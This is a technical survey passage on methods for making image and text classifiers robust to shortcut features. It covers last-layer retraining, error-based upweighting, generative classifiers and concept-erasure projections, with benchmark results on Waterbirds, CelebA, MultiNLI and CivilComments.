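For two classes with labels $y_i=\pm1$ and $m$ examples in the balanced subset, the fit solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h(x_i)+b)}\right)+\alpha\sum_k |w_k| .$$

In a balanced subset, the background doesn't predict the label, so a weight on a feature that encodes only the background does little to lower the loss. The penalty on weight size then pushes that weight toward zero.

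The penalty matters because the subset is small. Waterbirds has 133 held-out images in each of its two smallest groups, so a balanced subset has 532 images, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. With so few examples, some irrelevant features will fit the labels by chance, and an $\ell_1$ penalty can set their weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging also helped on CelebA, where a single fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

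The penalty strength $\alpha$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the held-out set, chose the $\alpha$ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

The next table compares standard training with three versions of the method. One retrains the last layer on balanced held-out data, as described above. Another uses a balanced subset of the original training data instead. The third also retrains the layer on training data, but leaves the minority groups out of the first round of training. All figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs, with ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

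| Benchmark | Standard training | Held-out data | Training data | Training data, minority left out of first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

With held-out data, the method roughly matched the figures that Kirichenko and colleagues quote for Group DRO on every benchmark except MultiNLI, where it was 3 points behind. It needed group labels only for the held-out set, but average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points when each group was weighted by its share of the training data.

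On the image datasets, the gains would look much smaller compared with the better-tuned standard training of Idrissi and colleagues. But DFR depends much less on such tuning. With one choice of settings, standard training reached only 24.1% on Waterbirds, and retraining the last layer of that same network raised this to 88.0%.

Reusing the training data to retrain the last layer works less well because the network has already fitted those examples. It represents the few minority images it trained on differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to the training images is tuned to the wrong distribution. On CelebA, leaving blond men out of the first round of training raised the final result from 80.7% to 89.0% with no additional data.

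Much of the benefit comes from the balanced data itself. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced held-out set alone and reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Using the skewed main training set as well therefore added about four points on each. Reinitialising more of the already trained network didn't help. CelebA accuracy was 83.0% when the last residual block was retrained from scratch and 77.8% when all layers were. On Waterbirds, retraining all layers gave only 35.6%, because a few hundred images are too few to train a ResNet-50 from scratch.

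### Why did retraining help without balanced groups?

Retraining the last layer can help even when the groups in the retraining set are as unbalanced as those in the training data. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found this by splitting each training set at random, using 95% for ordinary training and 5% to train a new last layer. Both rounds balanced the classes but not the groups. The paper called the improvement a "free lunch" and did not determine its cause.

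*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) begins with an explanation for why last-layer retraining works, based on neural collapse. Late in training, the representations of all training examples in a class tend to converge on the class mean. Majority examples dominate that mean, so a last layer that separates the means might rely on the shortcut. Collapse happens only on examples the network was trained on, so held-out representations would stay spread out. A new last layer fitted to them might then approach the max-margin classifier, which in some settings has the best possible worst-group accuracy.

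The explanation requires the training representations to collapse. Hill and colleagues measured this with

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of the representations around their own class means, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would bring this to zero. Storing the two matrices for a ResNet-50 would take 150 GiB, so they estimated the trace from products with a few random vectors, which takes about 2.3 MiB.

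The measure didn't approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data also stayed within a factor of ten of each other, so they didn't show the contrast that the explanation depends on.

The evidence didn't support the max-margin part of the explanation either. After ten times the usual training, the new last layer still hadn't converged to the max-margin classifier. The smallest margin in a group was also only weakly correlated with that group's test accuracy (0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds and −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments). Those correlations are rough because they come from only three random seeds, but the absence of collapse is enough to reject the explanation for ordinary training runs.

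Hill and colleagues then tested whether group balance was responsible. They varied the group ratio, which is the size of a class's minority group divided by the size of its majority group, setting it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 separately in the training and held-out sets. They kept the amount of data in each round fixed and gave the standard-training baseline the held-out examples as extra training data. Retraining produced clear gains only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set. When the held-out set had a lower ratio, retraining tended to reduce worst-group accuracy.

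They also report that the worst-group accuracies of standard training and of retraining were strongly correlated, with average coefficients of about 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but around 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. This shows only that the two accuracies rise and fall together, so the direct comparison of group ratios is better evidence for the explanation.

The result was the same on the benchmarks with their natural proportions. With no class balancing in either round, retraining on equally skewed data either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it unchanged to within one standard deviation. The results on the two image datasets also held for Swin-Tiny, a transformer about the size of a ResNet-50. MultiNLI was a partial exception to the benefit of balanced data, because accuracy there fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite work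 showing that the best mix for MultiNLI contains more majority examples.

Hill and colleagues trace the earlier gains on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. The 2023 experiments balanced the classes by drawing rare ones more often, which can badly damage worst-group accuracy when training a whole network for many passes over the data. Fitting a linear layer on a frozen representation doesn't have this instability, so retraining the last layer recovers the accuracy lost in the first round of training. The damage probably has the same cause as the tendency of fixed weights to lose their effect in networks large enough to memorise their training data.

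Hill and colleagues point out that class-balanced retraining on Waterbirds usually uses the official validation set, where each kind of bird is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. This explains the results with the validation set, but not any gain from retraining on the images held out in the 95/5 split, which came from the skewed training data. On CelebA and CivilComments, a few combinations of balancing methods also beat every version of standard training by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that which examples are used for retraining may matter in these cases.

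Group balance therefore explains most, but not quite all, of the effect. It also helps explain automatic feature reweighting, which needs no group labels but gives more weight to held-out examples that the network performs poorly on, many of them from minority groups. Every form of last-layer retraining assumes that standard training learns the core feature even when the shortcut is much easier to learn. Hill and colleagues note that there is still no substantial theory for this assumption.

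### When the core feature is missing

The assumption can fail. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on artificial images with two halves. The top half, the shortcut, shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on images in which the shortcut matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time.

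When the halves always agreed, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. Blacking out the top half could still sway the answer, because a black rectangle looks more like a 1 than a 0, so Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to balanced data and measured how well it recovered the bottom half. With 95% or 99% agreement, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. With 100% agreement, it still worked for digits and clothes but failed for cars and trucks.

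Even the success with clothes may not show that the network had learned the core feature. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on only the top halves of the images, which lack the core feature, then fitted a new last layer to the full images. The control scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles, compared with 50% for guessing, so general-purpose image features were enough to separate coats from dresses. At 100% agreement, the original network clearly beat the control only on digits, by 99% to 92%.

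The failure on vehicles fits the XOR analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which the network hardly learns the core feature when exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough. Some accuracy is lost even with simpler images. On coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut, a small network reached 94.5% accuracy when colour and label were unrelated. With exceptions in 0.5% of the training images, accuracy fell to 0% after standard training, and retraining the last layer raised it to 80.4%. With no exceptions, accuracy after retraining the last layer was 77.3%.

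A large pretrained network can also have core features that a new last layer doesn't fully use. ImageNet classifiers often rely on texture rather than shape. On images whose shape and texture point to different classes, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape's class in 21.4% of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining its last layer on a version of ImageNet with the original textures replaced. A network trained from scratch on the same altered images reached 81.4%.

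### Neurons that mix the two features

The last layer can only reweight the features that earlier layers compute. Suppose one neuron responds to both a bird and its background, with activation $h_k=c+s$, where $c$ comes from the core feature and $s$ from the shortcut. Its weight multiplies both parts, so reducing the influence of $s$ also reduces that of $c$. The last layer could cancel $s$ by subtracting another neuron that responds only to the shortcut, but the $\ell_1$ penalty discourages such combinations.

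Le and colleagues looked for neurons of this kind in photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, where nearly half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch stuck to the skin. DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on this dataset and 65% on Waterbirds. Many of the discarded neurons responded mainly to the patches or to image borders, as intended. But some neurons that kept large weights responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and switched to the patch when one was present.

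These observations come from activation maps, which highlight the image regions that contribute to a neuron's output. Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets. The group accuracies provide a separate check.

| Group | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
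| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under standard training. Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy of any group, which was 77.7% after retraining, for benign lesions without a patch.

The low accuracy on malignant lesions seems to come from the shortage of malignant examples or their difficulty rather than from the patches, since standard training did equally badly on them with and without a patch. After retraining, a patch made the model more accurate on both classes, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. A possible reason is that no malignant image had a real patch, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some of them. If the network can tell pasted patches from real ones, the kind of patch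 indicates the class in both the held-out set and the test set. The results support their conclusion that the model still responds to patches, but the artificial test images make it hard to attribute this to the last layer alone.

### Using features from every layer

Core information can also disappear before the last layer, because training doesn't reward a network for preserving information that its final answer doesn't use. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore let the new classifier use earlier layers too. After standard training, they join the features from all layers into one vector and fit a linear classifier to group-balanced data. A group-lasso penalty pushes all the weights attached to an unhelpful feature towards zero together. They then score each feature by the length of its weight vector, keep the highest-scoring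 percentage, and train a final linear layer on those features with balanced held-out data.

They compared this with ordinary DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and HAM10000, another collection of skin-lesion images, using a ResNet-50 and five random seeds.

| Dataset | Last-layer features | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| HAM10000 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 90.9 |

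The case for the extra features is fairly weak. The 88.6% on CelebA is about what Kirichenko and colleagues had already obtained from the last layer alone. On HAM10000, the gain is smaller than the last-layer result's standard deviation of 2.6 points, and on Waterbirds the extra features reduced worst-group accuracy. Most of the selected features came from late layers anyway. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more of them came from early layers, which they attribute to strong shortcut features there. A larger set of features therefore also gives the classifier more shortcuts to use.

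A convolutional network can also mix features when it combines information from different parts of an image. ResNet-50, for example, averages the activations over all locations before the last layer, so the bird and the background end up in the same vector. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) keeps the convolutional layers frozen but trains a small attention module that weights each location's contribution. The paper also applies this method and DFR to a network trained with spectral decoupling, a loss designed to improve the representation. It concludes that better feature learning and later retraining complement each other, because a new module or last layer can use only the information that the frozen network kept.

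## What can be done when the groups are not labelled?

Deep Feature Reweighting needs group labels only for a held-out set, but someone still has to know what the shortcut is and annotate it. For toxic comments, that means marking every demographic identity each comment mentions. Most methods that avoid this work use the mistakes of a briefly trained network as a rough list of minority examples, because such a network gets the minority groups wrong.

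### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into a short algorithm:

1. Train a network on the whole training set with standard training, and stop after $T$ steps.
2. Collect the error set $E$, which contains the training examples that this network misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with $u$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
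4. Train a second network on the new set with standard training.

The second network therefore minimises

$$u\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

If the first network used only the background on Waterbirds, $E$ would contain the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. With $u=19$, these would count as 3,496 and 1,064 images. There are 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, so the background would no longer predict the label. The first network's stopping time matters because $E$ is empty if the network has fitted every training image.

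Across the four benchmarks, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over standard training and closed 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO. Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell by 4.2 points.

An earlier method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side and deliberately biases the first. The biased network uses the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct class and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so the examples the network already gets right count the most. The second network weights each example by $L_1/(L_1+L_2)$, where $L_1$ is the biased network's loss and $L_2$ is its own. If the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.6, the weight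 is $2.30/(2.30+0.51)\approx0.82$. Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice performed better than Learning from Failure, and much better than a method that picks out the highest-loss examples again in every batch. They say that alternating between the two networks generally destabilises training.

### Weighting held-out examples by confidence

Just Train Twice only records whether the first network was right or wrong. Automatic feature reweighting, which *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) introduced, uses the network's confidence and retrains only the last layer. After standard training, it computes the probability $\hat p_i$ that the network gives to the correct class of each held-out example, and then fits a new last layer with these weights:

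$$\omega_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of held-out examples, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, and $\gamma\ge0$ controls how strongly the weights favour examples that the network predicts badly.

With $\gamma=4$, two examples of the same class with $\hat p=0.10$ and $\hat p=0.95$ have exponentials $e^{-0.4}\approx0.670$ and $e^{-3.8}\approx0.0224$. The first example, which is predicted badly, therefore gets $e^{3.4}\approx30$ times as much weight.

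Whether this balances the groups depends on $\gamma$. Suppose every waterbird on land had $\hat p=0.10$, every waterbird on water had $\hat p=0.95$, and the groups made up 5% and 95% of the class. The two groups would have equal total weight when $e^{0.85\gamma}=19$, or $\gamma\approx3.5$. At $\gamma=4$, the minority group would already have 61% of the weight. Real predictions vary within each group, so the best value is hard to calculate in advance. In an example from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, $\gamma=4.4$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight.

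With $\gamma=0$, only the class weights remain, which gives class-balanced last-layer retraining. Each class then has equal influence, but the group proportions within a class are unchanged. About 15% of the faces in CelebA are blond, so balancing the classes raises blond men's share of the total weight from 0.9% to nearly 3%, but they still make up about 6% of the blond class.

### When the mistakes are not minority examples

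A first model's mistakes can also come from wrong labels. Suppose there are two classes, a minority share $\lambda$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels that are wrong at random. A model that predicts only from the shortcut will disagree with the labels of correctly labelled minority examples and mislabelled majority examples. The mislabelled share of its error set is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\lambda)}{\varepsilon(1-\lambda)+\lambda(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

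With a 5% minority, 1% wrong labels would make up 16% of the first model's errors, and 5% wrong labels would make up half. With a 1% minority, 5% wrong labels would make up 84%. So once wrong labels are more common than minority examples, the errors are mostly label noise. Just Train Twice then copies the mislabelled examples many times, and automatic feature reweighting gives them some of its highest weights. A better first model doesn't solve this, because a model that has learned the core feature gets most minority examples right, and an even larger share of its remaining errors are wrong labels or hard examples.

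The guesses also get worse when the network learns the shortcut slowly. Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun, a dataset in which the label is the type of scene and the shortcut is an object that an image generator added. In one version, each class always had the same kind of object, such as a golf ball. In the other, the object could be any of three kinds, which takes longer to learn. The table gives worst-group accuracy. SPARE clusters an early network's outputs within each class and then samples the clusters equally, while EIIL looks for the grouping that the first network is most sensitive to and then applies Group DRO.

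| Method | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Balanced sampling with true group labels | 64.4 | 69.9 |

The slow shortcut did less damage under standard training, but Just Train Twice and SPARE corrected it less well. When the shortcut takes longer to learn, the network already relies partly on the core feature early in training, so it gets some minority examples right and the methods assign those examples to the majority group. EIIL didn't lose accuracy, but it was still 4 points behind balanced sampling.

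A first model can also make too few mistakes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) left Just Train Twice out of their CivilComments tests because BERT's error rate was only about 3%, which they considered too low for upweighting to work. Stopping the first model's training earlier might have helped, but someone would then have to choose when to stop.

### Looking for the shortcut in the representation

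Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe* (2025), use mistakes differently. If a network calls both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", their representations probably share something that led to this answer. Since the birds belong to different classes, the shared part is unlikely to be the core feature. The method has three steps:

1. Sort the held-out examples of each class by loss and split them into two halves. From each half, keep the examples on which the network is most confident.
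2. Freeze the network and learn a matrix $A$ whose $K$ columns span a small part of the representation. The projection $P_A=A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$ keeps only that part of $h(x)$. Choose $A$ so that the last layer still gives the network's original answer, right or wrong, when it receives $P_A h(x)$ instead of $h(x)$. A penalty on $\lVert P_A h(x)-h(x)\rVert^2$ keeps the projection close to the original.
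3. Freeze $A$ and retrain the last layer to minimise $L_{\text{full}}/L_{\text{projected}}$, where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss on the true labels from the full representation and $L_{\text{projected}}$ is the loss from the projection alone.

This ratio is small when the last layer predicts well from the full representation and badly from the projection. Zheng and colleagues multiply the ratio by a constant to set the strength of the correction. As described, the constant can't change which last layer minimizes the ratio, so the effect they report from varying it probably has another cause, such as the size of the training steps.

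They tested the method without any group labels. They gave every correction method the same half of the validation set for retraining and used the other half to choose settings by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class. They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, with three random seeds. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the shortcut features are combinations of race and gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

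| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3 | 45.6 | 22.0 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 40.6 | 60.4 | 71.6 | 68.3 |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | 90.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.7 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 66.6 | 74.6 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 79.9 |

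ShortcutProbe had the highest worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, but it was far ahead of class-balanced retraining only on CelebA. Its half-point lead on Waterbirds is smaller than the variation between seeds. Compared with standard training, average test accuracy was 1.7 points higher on Waterbirds and 0.4 higher on MultiNLI, but 3.8 lower on CelebA, 3.7 lower on CivilComments and 11.8 lower on CheXpert.

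The 5.6-point gain from retraining the last layer in the MultiNLI column is a little puzzling. The dataset's classes are already balanced, so class balancing can't explain the gain, and Hill and colleagues found that standard training did better on MultiNLI than any version of last-layer retraining. One possible reason for the different results is that Hill and colleagues added the held-out examples to their standard baseline's training data, while Zheng and colleagues describe training theirs only on the training set.

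It's also unclear how much of ShortcutProbe's gain comes from finding the shortcut. On CheXpert, the method still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned matrix with a random one. It worked best with six columns, the same as the number of shortcut features in that dataset, but columns are directions in the representation and needn't correspond to features one to one. The second step also uses the correctly classified examples to choose the projection, so nothing in that step keeps core features out of it.

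The method also did well on photographs of animals from the NICO dataset. The test images showed each animal in a setting absent from its training images. Average accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 75.9% for standard training and 86.2% for the best of the other methods.

### Changing the training objective

Generative classifiers avoid guessing the groups altogether. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, how likely the input is for each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

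$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ p_\theta(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

A generative classifier has to learn to reproduce the whole picture, so it must learn about the bird too, even though the background is enough to predict most Waterbirds labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers for images and text in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*.

One approach classifies images with a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from pictures given their class. To classify a new image, it adds random noise several times, uses the model to predict the noise under each possible class, and chooses the class with the smallest error. For text, it uses a language model trained with a class marker at the start of every text. It runs a new text through the model once per class and chooses the class whose marker makes the words most probable.

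They trained every model from scratch, including the ordinary classifiers, and tuned them without group labels. The table compares accuracy on data like the training data ("usual") with worst-group accuracy ("worst").

| Benchmark | Standard, usual | Standard, worst | Class-balanced, worst | Generative, usual | Generative, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
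| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier's large gain on Waterbirds is over classifiers without pretraining. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training reached 80.3%, slightly more than the generative classifier's 79.4%. On CelebA, the generative classifier beat class balancing by only half a percentage point. It also did better on two benchmarks where the test data come from different places or times than the training data. On tissue slides from a new hospital, it reached 90.8%, against 78.3% for standard training, and on satellite images its worst-region accuracy was 35.8%, against 27.5%.

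Li and colleagues checked several explanations for the generative classifier's higher worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments, an ordinary classifier's gradient on majority examples quickly vanished, while the generative classifier's stayed about the same size throughout training. Training one network to predict both the text and the label gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% from predicting the label alone. The same architecture reached 61.4% when it predicted the text given the label. Using larger ordinary networks didn't close the gap on Waterbirds.

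The advantage depends on the core feature being consistent, which a small Gaussian example makes clear. Let the core feature have mean $y$, where $y=\pm1$, and variance $\sigma^2$. Let the shortcut equal $yB$ with probability 0.9 and $-yB$ otherwise. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, weights each of these features by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class:

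$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{2}{\sigma^2},\qquad w_{\text{shortcut}}=\frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2}\approx\frac{4.4}{B}$$

A typical core value of 1 adds about $2/\sigma^2$ to the score, and a typical shortcut value of $B$ adds about 4.4. With $\sigma=0.15$, the core value adds about 89, so the classifier nearly ignores the shortcut. With $\sigma=0.6$, the core value adds only about 5.6. In the simulations, linear discriminant analysis had almost no gap between majority and minority accuracy at $\sigma=0.15$, but it did worse than logistic regression on both measures at $\sigma=0.6$.

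On CivilComments, accuracy on ordinary data fell by 10.8 points. Li and colleagues also say that these classifiers, especially the diffusion models, take too much computation to be practical, because each prediction requires at least one run of the network per class.

### The group labels used for tuning

Just Train Twice trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose its settings. They picked the stopping time, number of copies, learning rate and weight penalty by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set, and they call those labels essential. The next table shows how much Just Train Twice raised or lowered worst-group accuracy compared with standard training in three later tests.

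| Test | Group labels for tuning | Pretrained networks | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | +3.0 | +2.8 | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | Yes | +6.4 | −5.0 | +4.6 | +9.8 |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | +0.7 | −8.4 | – | +2.3 |

In the test by Zheng and colleagues, the average gain over the four benchmarks was about 4 points, a quarter of the original 16.2. The gains with group labels look small because Joshi and colleagues also used the labels to tune standard training. On CelebA, standard training reached 78.7% and Just Train Twice 81.5% with this tuning, compared with 45.6% and 40.6% without group labels. The two tests differ in other ways, but most of the accuracy on CelebA seems to come from tuning on labelled groups rather than from training twice.

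Class labels are a poor substitute for group labels in CelebA. Only about 6% of the blond people in its training data are men, so a model could misclassify every blond man and still get about 94% of that class right in data with the same proportions. The Waterbirds results look better partly because someone who knew about the shortcut balanced the backgrounds in its validation set, which helps with tuning even without the group labels.

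Just Train Twice depends most on tuning with group labels. ShortcutProbe, automatic feature reweighting and class-balanced retraining kept much more of their benefit without them, gaining 27 to 38 points on CelebA. But tuning matters a great deal for other methods too. Across the eight methods that Joshi and colleagues compared, the worst settings within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the best settings' worst-group accuracy.

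Tuning also takes a lot of computation. Joshi and colleagues estimate that methods that guess the groups need about 100 times as much as other methods, because each combination of settings requires guessing the groups, then training and evaluating a second network. They suggest measuring how accurately a method identifies which examples in the labelled validation set belong to a minority group, and training the second network only for the best guesses. This accuracy correlated strongly with the final worst-group accuracy, though somewhat less for SPARE. The approach saves most of the computation but still needs the labelled validation set.

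### Finding an unknown shortcut first

If someone can identify the shortcut, they can label the groups and use methods that need group labels. Identifying the shortcut also helps separate minority examples from label noise, because minority examples share a feature and random labelling errors don't.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) looks for such common features in images. It computes an attribution map for each image, showing how much each part contributed to the model's answer, and then clusters the maps. For example, a cluster in which the model always relies on the same corner may reveal a watermark. A person has to inspect the clusters and decide which ones show a shortcut, and can then use the clusters as group labels. The method works better for shortcuts with a recognisable position or shape than for diffuse ones such as overall brightness.

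For text, Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole process:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go along with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
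3. The program checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often when the pattern is present but the true label is different.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. If the probability of the associated label drops significantly, the program counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.
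5. The code for each confirmed pattern sorts the training data into groups, and Deep Feature Reweighting or another method uses them.

On MultiNLI, the statistical tests selected ten patterns. The fourth step confirmed nine of them for BERT, but only six for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern raised the odds of its associated label tenfold. As a further check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the process on film reviews, where the patterns were mostly words that express the sentiment itself. The process confirmed none of the 13 patterns they could test.

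UNMASK raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average test accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Ravuru and Srivastava compare the 71.8% with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained using human group labels. The comparison isn't exact, because that experiment merged all identities into one shortcut feature, while UNMASK's figure is the lowest over 16 separate groups. A fairer comparison used the same retraining method and changed only how the program found the patterns. Worst-group accuracy was 68.2% with single-word statistics and the same validation tests, and 65.1% with a language model's suggestions and no validation tests.

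Better patterns didn't help every correction method. With a method that trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only the shortcut features, UNMASK's patterns gave 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for single-word statistics. On MultiNLI, retraining only BERT's last layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without improving robustness. The largest improvement there came from a reweighted version of the two-model method, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set in which word overlap between the sentences is misleading.

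UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which leaves out topic, style and most shortcuts that depend on meaning. Its accepted edits also don't always keep the correct label (94 of 100 did in one sample), and removing several patterns in one edit can overstate the effect of each.

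## Can the shortcut be removed from the model's internal representation?

After training with group DRO, Deng and colleagues' CelebA network still encoded gender in its representation, and a new last layer fitted to skewed data used gender again. If the representation no longer contained the shortcut, no later layer could use it.

Researchers have tried to remove shortcuts from a model's internal representation by deleting a concept direction, by training the model to ignore that direction, and by switching off individual features of a sparse autoencoder. All three methods assume that the model stores the shortcut and the core feature separately enough to remove the shortcut without losing the core feature.

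### Projecting out a concept direction

Suppose the background of a bird photograph varies along a unit vector $v$ in the representation $h$. Subtracting the component along $v$ gives

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v .$$

Two photographs whose representations differ only along $v$ now look identical to every later layer.

The difficulty is finding $v$, the direction to remove. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the shortcut from the representation, takes the classifier's weight vector as $v$, and projects it out. It then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats until no linear classifier predicts the shortcut better than guessing. For a shortcut with two values, each round removes one dimension from the representation.

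LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, gets there in a single step. Belrose and colleagues published it in 2023. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the representation, and let $\delta$ be the difference between its mean with the shortcut and its mean without. For a shortcut with two values and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula reduces to

$$h'=h-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

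The fraction is a linear estimate of how much of the shortcut an example contains, and the formula subtracts that much of $\delta$. The covariance between $h$ and the shortcut is proportional to $\delta$, and the subtracted term has the same covariance with the shortcut, so the edited representation has none. Its mean is then the same for examples with and without the shortcut, so a linear classifier trained with logistic loss can't predict the shortcut better than a constant guess. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE moves the representations the least in mean squared distance.

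The guarantee doesn't extend to non-linear classifiers. Suppose the representations of photographs over land were spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and those of photographs over water around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. LEACE would have nothing to remove because the two means would already be equal. A small network could still tell the backgrounds apart by the radius, and so could the model's own later layers if several follow the edited one.

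P-ClArC is a projection method for image models. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes it as one of a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation, which represent a confounder by a concept direction. P-ClArC gives every example the same value along that direction, usually the average $m$ over examples without the shortcut:

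$$h'=h-(v\cdot h-m)\,v$$

Removing the shortcut from the model's internal representation takes little compute, since it adds one small operation between two layers and requires no training. But the corrected model may put every example in the same class.

For example, let $c=+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let $s=+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. Suppose the network computes the score $3s+c$ and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. The network gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. If P-ClArC treats land as the absence of the shortcut, it sets $s=-1$ for every image. The scores become $-2$ for waterbirds and $-4$ for landbirds, so the network answers "landbird" every time.

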